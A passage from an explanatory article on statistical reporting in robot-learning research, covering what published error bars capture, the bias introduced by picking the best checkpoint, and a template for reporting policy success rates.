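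The interval is still more informative than the p-value, because a p-value of 0.037 doesn't show that the new method's advantage could be as small as 1 point or as large as 17. A workshop deciding whether to change methods needs to know that range. The sign-flip test can also give an interval, made up of every assumed gap that the test doesn't reject. Here it runs from the smallest of the five differences to the largest, 1 to 18 points. Its confidence level is 93.75%, because it misses the true gap only when all five differences fall on the same side of that gap, which happens in 2 of the 32 sign patterns. Reporting the interval with that level is more useful than reporting only that five pairs, all favoring the new method, showed no significant difference.

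## What do published error bars cover, and what should a results table state?

The error bars in five robotics papers from 2026 cover different things, though five papers are too few to show how common each practice is. Three of these papers came up earlier. Of the other two, *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 tokenizers, which turn a robot's continuous movements into short strings of symbols for a network to predict. *Memory Without Curation* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gave robot policies a memory of what they had seen and done.

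| Paper | Error bar | Training runs behind one bar |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 95% bootstrap interval over pooled episodes | One |
| Wu and colleagues | Beta posterior over pooled episodes | One |
| *Reverse to Advance* | 95% Wilson interval over episodes, with training seeds in a separate table | One per task |
| *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* | Standard deviation over seeds, beside a 95% interval over episodes | Three |
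| *PAVE* | Standard deviation over seeds | Three on the robot, five in simulation |

By the papers' own descriptions, these bars cover episodes or training seeds. None covers the choice of demonstration set.

### Bars from a single training run

The LIBERO benchmark has 40 tasks with 50 fixed start states each. Chen and colleagues ran each policy once from every state, then resampled the 2,000 pooled results as if they were independent (a flat bootstrap). When they added their new training method, ProAct, to a tokenizer called TF-RVQ-S, success fell from 53.8 ± 2.2% to 48.1 ± 2.2%. The intervals don't overlap, so the second policy is probably worse than the first from start states like these. But each number comes from one trained tokenizer and one trained policy, so the result doesn't show that ProAct harms this design.

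Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They trained each tokenizer once to cover more designs, and they rely on trends that recur across many comparisons. A reader can also combine the comparisons in a paired t interval that treats each tokenizer design as one data point. ProAct raised success for seven of the eight designs, and the average gain across all eight was 21.8 points. The eight differences have a standard deviation of 16.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of 8 to 36 points. This interval includes random variation between training runs, because each design had its own runs. It applies to other designs only if these eight resemble a random sample of them, which is doubtful because they come from a few related families.

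They also measured how much success rates vary between policy training runs. They trained ten policies with each of two fixed tokenizers and tested every policy on the same 300 episodes per task. On Square, the robomimic task with the nut and the rod, the success rates had standard deviations of 4.3 points for one tokenizer and 5.8 for the other. The finite number of test episodes accounts for at most about 2.9 points of either figure, and subtracting that variance leaves standard deviations of at least 3.2 and 5.0 points between policies. The second tokenizer's ten policies ranged from 44% to 61%. A reader who saw only one of them, with its episode interval of about ±6 points, could easily misjudge the other nine.

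The word "seed" can make this difference easy to miss. One of their table captions gives "10 seeds × 30 episodes per task", but those seeds set the starting conditions of the test episodes, and the results all come from one policy.

Wu and colleagues follow the Toyota study in plotting a Beta posterior for each success rate. On RMBench, a simulated benchmark of nine tasks that require memory, their policy succeeded in 72.8% of 900 episodes, and the middle 95% of the posterior spans about 70% to 76%. They list only one training seed for each of their two training stages, so the posterior does not include variation between training runs.

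Pooling the tasks also makes this posterior too wide for a claim about these nine tasks and far too narrow for a claim about memory tasks in general. The policy succeeded every time on four tasks but in only 6% of episodes on another. The average over these nine tasks has a standard error of 0.9 points, while the pooled posterior implies 1.5. If the nine tasks are treated as a random sample of memory tasks, their averages give a standard error of nearly 13 points. Wu and colleagues do say that the posterior doesn't show variation across tasks.

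Their second benchmark restores 50 start states per task from recorded demonstrations, and the policies also train on 50 demonstrations per task. If the start states come from those same 50 demonstrations, the posterior describes how well a policy performs from start states it saw in training.

### Bars that involve several training seeds

*Physical Time* describes its 95% intervals for LIBERO as uncertainty about each tested policy's success rate. On the longest tasks, however, the reported interval is ±0.9 points, as narrow as one for the pooled episodes of all three policies. An interval for one policy's 500 episodes would be about ±1.5 points.

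The three policies' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, less than the 0.8 expected by chance from independent tests of 500 episodes. The paper's 24 results for a rival memory design, on three other tasks, show the same pattern. Testing all the policies from the same start states could explain it, because a hard set of states would lower every score. In that case, the spread across seeds omits variation from the choice of start states, and the episode interval doesn't include variation between training runs. Claims about new runs and new start states would need a crossed analysis of the individual results.

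The error bars in *PAVE* come closest to supporting a claim about a training method. On a real robot, its policies succeeded in 85.7 ± 3.5% of episodes on an organising task, compared with 80.0 ± 1.0% for a control that lacked one part of the method. Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over three seeds, with 100 trials per seed. A Welch interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 14 points. On a pouring task, the scores were 92.0 ± 2.0% and 84.7 ± 1.5%, giving an interval of about 3 to 11 points. So the evidence for an improvement is good on pouring but inconclusive on organising, which isn't obvious from the standard deviations. If the methods shared seeds, publishing the three scores for each method would also let readers pair them by seed.

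### When extra demonstrations seem to hurt

In the earlier object-catching result from *DynamicManip*, one policy trained on 50 demonstrations had a success rate about 17 points lower than one trained on 10, with each tested in 100 trials.

Chance in testing is an unlikely explanation. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 7 points, and equally good policies would produce a gap this large in only about 1.4% of experiments. Chance in training is much harder to exclude:

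| Assumed standard deviation between training runs | Probability of a gap of 17 points or more if both settings are equally good |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.4% |
| 5 points | 9% |
| 10 points | 28% |

The episode intervals in *DynamicManip* can't show which row applies. Finding out would take several training runs for each number of demonstrations.

*Reverse to Advance* shows how repeating training with several seeds can help readers interpret a change in score. Its robot improves over six rounds by learning from recordings it collects itself, with a new batch replacing the previous one each round. In one run, success at picking up and placing a cube dropped from 95% in the second round to 85% in the third. Two other seeds improved over the same step, from 75% to 87.5% and from 85% to 87.5%, so the average rose slightly. Without them, readers might suspect that the new batch was worse or that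 further training had done damage. With 40 trials per score, the drop in the first run could also be due to chance in the test trials alone (p = 0.26).

In the paper's original experiment, the final success rate was at least 92.5% on each of four tasks in a simulator called Isaac Lab. In three repeated runs on the same tasks, success on the cylinder task averaged 87%. The lower figure matters to readers who want to know how well the method handles cylinders, but it doesn't undermine the paper's main claim, because average success over the four tasks rose from about 31% to 95% in the repeated runs.

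### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Researchers usually save a network many times during training, test some of these checkpoints and report the best result. The checkpoint with the highest score may be better than the others, but it probably also benefited from chance in its test. Its score therefore overestimates its true performance on average, even though each test was unbiased.

Suppose that every checkpoint has the same true success rate p, and that the laboratory tests K of them in m independent episodes each. The average best score is approximately

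$$p + c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}},$$

where c_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 2.16 for forty. With a true rate of 60%, the average best scores are as follows.

| Checkpoints tested | 50 episodes each | 500 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 63.4% |
| 40 | 74.6% | 64.7% |

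An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because its formula assumes that the score wasn't chosen for being high. With 40 checkpoints and 50 episodes each, the 95% Wilson interval around the best score contains the true success rate of 60% in only 32% of experiments.

Training more seeds doesn't help either. If the laboratory averages the best checkpoint score from each run, the average settles near 74.6% as the number of runs grows. Selection also makes the runs look more consistent than they are. The best scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs, compared with 7 for a checkpoint fixed in advance. A t interval over three such runs would almost never include 60%.

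The bias is usually smaller in practice. If all the checkpoints run from the same start states, an easy set raises every score and can't favour one checkpoint. With the variances from the 60% example, sharing start states reduces the bias for 40 checkpoints from about 15 points to 13. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to behave alike, which leaves fewer independent chances of a lucky score.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score does some good when checkpoints differ in quality. Suppose 40 checkpoints have true success rates with a standard deviation of 5 points around 60%, and each is tested on 50 episodes. On average, the highest test score would be about 78%, but that checkpoint's true success rate would be about 66%. The selected checkpoint would be 6 points better than average, and its score would overstate its true success rate by 12 points.

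Reporting each method's best checkpoint can overstate or understate the difference between methods. A method tested at more checkpoints has more chances of a lucky result. When the number of checkpoints is equal, the method with the lower success rate usually gains more because it has more room to rise. If two methods truly succeed in 60% and 95% of episodes at every checkpoint, their best results over 40 checkpoints would average about 75% and nearly 100%, so the reported gap would be about 25 points instead of 35.

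The example of 40 checkpoints with 50 episodes each follows a widely used protocol from the paper that introduced the robomimic benchmark, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). For policies that received object positions, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs and tested every 50, which gives 40 checkpoints. For policies that learned from camera images, they trained for 600 epochs and tested every 20, which gives 30. Each test had 50 episodes. They took the highest success rate from each run and averaged these rates over three seeds.

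They tested so many checkpoints because a low error on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to success. The highest score helps show whether training ever produced a good policy. But it overstates how well the selected policy would do in a new test, and it makes other ways of choosing a checkpoint look worse than they are.

Choosing a design by its test score creates the same bias. Wu and colleagues tried six memory sizes on RMBench, got average success rates from 67.0% to 72.7%, and made the best size their default. Each average covers 900 episodes, so luck in the test episodes would inflate the best score by only about one point. The bias could be larger if success also varies between training runs, which they didn't measure.

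### How to report a selected policy

The simplest remedy is to decide before testing to report the final checkpoint's score. Chen and colleagues did this for their largest models, stopping after 50,000 training steps. They note that the models were still improving, so the scores show what each method achieves in that many steps.

Averaging the last few checkpoints also avoids selecting the best-scoring one. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports the average of the last ten checkpoints beside the best score, so readers can see the difference. The average describes a typical late checkpoint and is less sensitive to a brief drop in performance during training.

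A laboratory can also select a checkpoint without using test episodes. For the rest of their simulations, Chen and colleagues chose the one that best predicted held-out demonstrations. This method may pick a mediocre policy, but it does not bias that policy's test score.

If the laboratory needs to choose a checkpoint by success rate, it should retest the chosen one from fresh start states and report only that score. The start states must be fresh because a deterministic simulator would reproduce the lucky result exactly from the old ones. If choosing among 40 checkpoints took 2,000 episodes, a 200-episode retest adds only 10% to the testing. With several training runs, the laboratory should select and retest a checkpoint from each run, so that the average retest score describes the whole procedure, including the selection.

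### A template for results

A results table should show what the laboratory sampled more than once, what the policies shared, and how the laboratory chose the policies. The template below covers two invented studies: one of the robot arm's single policy, and one in simulation with ten separately recorded demonstration sets.

| Item | One policy on a real robot | Several demonstration sets in simulation |
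|---|---|---|
| Claim | This policy's success rate from new positions in the marked area | The method's average success rate with 50 new demonstrations from the same operator |
| Demonstration sets | 1 set of 50 | 10 sets of 50 |
| Training seeds per set | 1 | 2, so 20 policies |
| Start states | 100 positions, drawn at random by computer | 100 new ones for each policy |
| Episodes per start state | 1 | 1 |
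| What was shared | One robot and one room | Each set's demonstrations, by its two policies; one operator, by all sets |
| Unit treated as independent (or resampled) | Episode | Demonstration set, after averaging its two policies |
| Interval | 95% Wilson | 95% t interval over ten set averages |
| Selection rule | Best of three checkpoints on 20 other positions, then retested | Final checkpoint, fixed before training |
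| Result | 78 of 100, interval 69% to 85% | 62%, interval 55% to 69% |
| Released results | All 160 episodes, with the 60 used for selection marked | All 2,000 episodes |

The robot study could summarise its result as follows:

> The selected policy succeeded in 78 of 100 new trials from random positions in the marked area (95% interval 69% to 85%). We trained once, so the interval does not cover variation from retraining.

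This sentence is not a claim about the imitation-learning method. It also applies only to the marked area, because the trials don't show how the policy would perform elsewhere on the table.

The simulation study can make a broader claim:

> With 50 demonstrations from this operator, the method produced policies that succeeded in 62% of episodes on average (95% interval 55% to 69%, from ten separately recorded demonstration sets with two training seeds each).

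The interval covers new recordings, new training seeds and new start states, but not new operators. It also doesn't give the range in which a single new policy's success rate would fall. If the laboratory had tested all 20 policies from one list of 100 start states, it would have to add "from these 100 start states" to its claim or use an interval that also covers the choice of list.

The released file should have one row per episode, with the score and labels for the demonstration set, training seed, checkpoint and start state. Studies on real robots should add the date and time, because lighting and wear can change between sessions. With these labels, readers can regroup the episodes to compute an interval for a different claim. Someone planning a new study can also use them to estimate the variance components, as far as the design allows.
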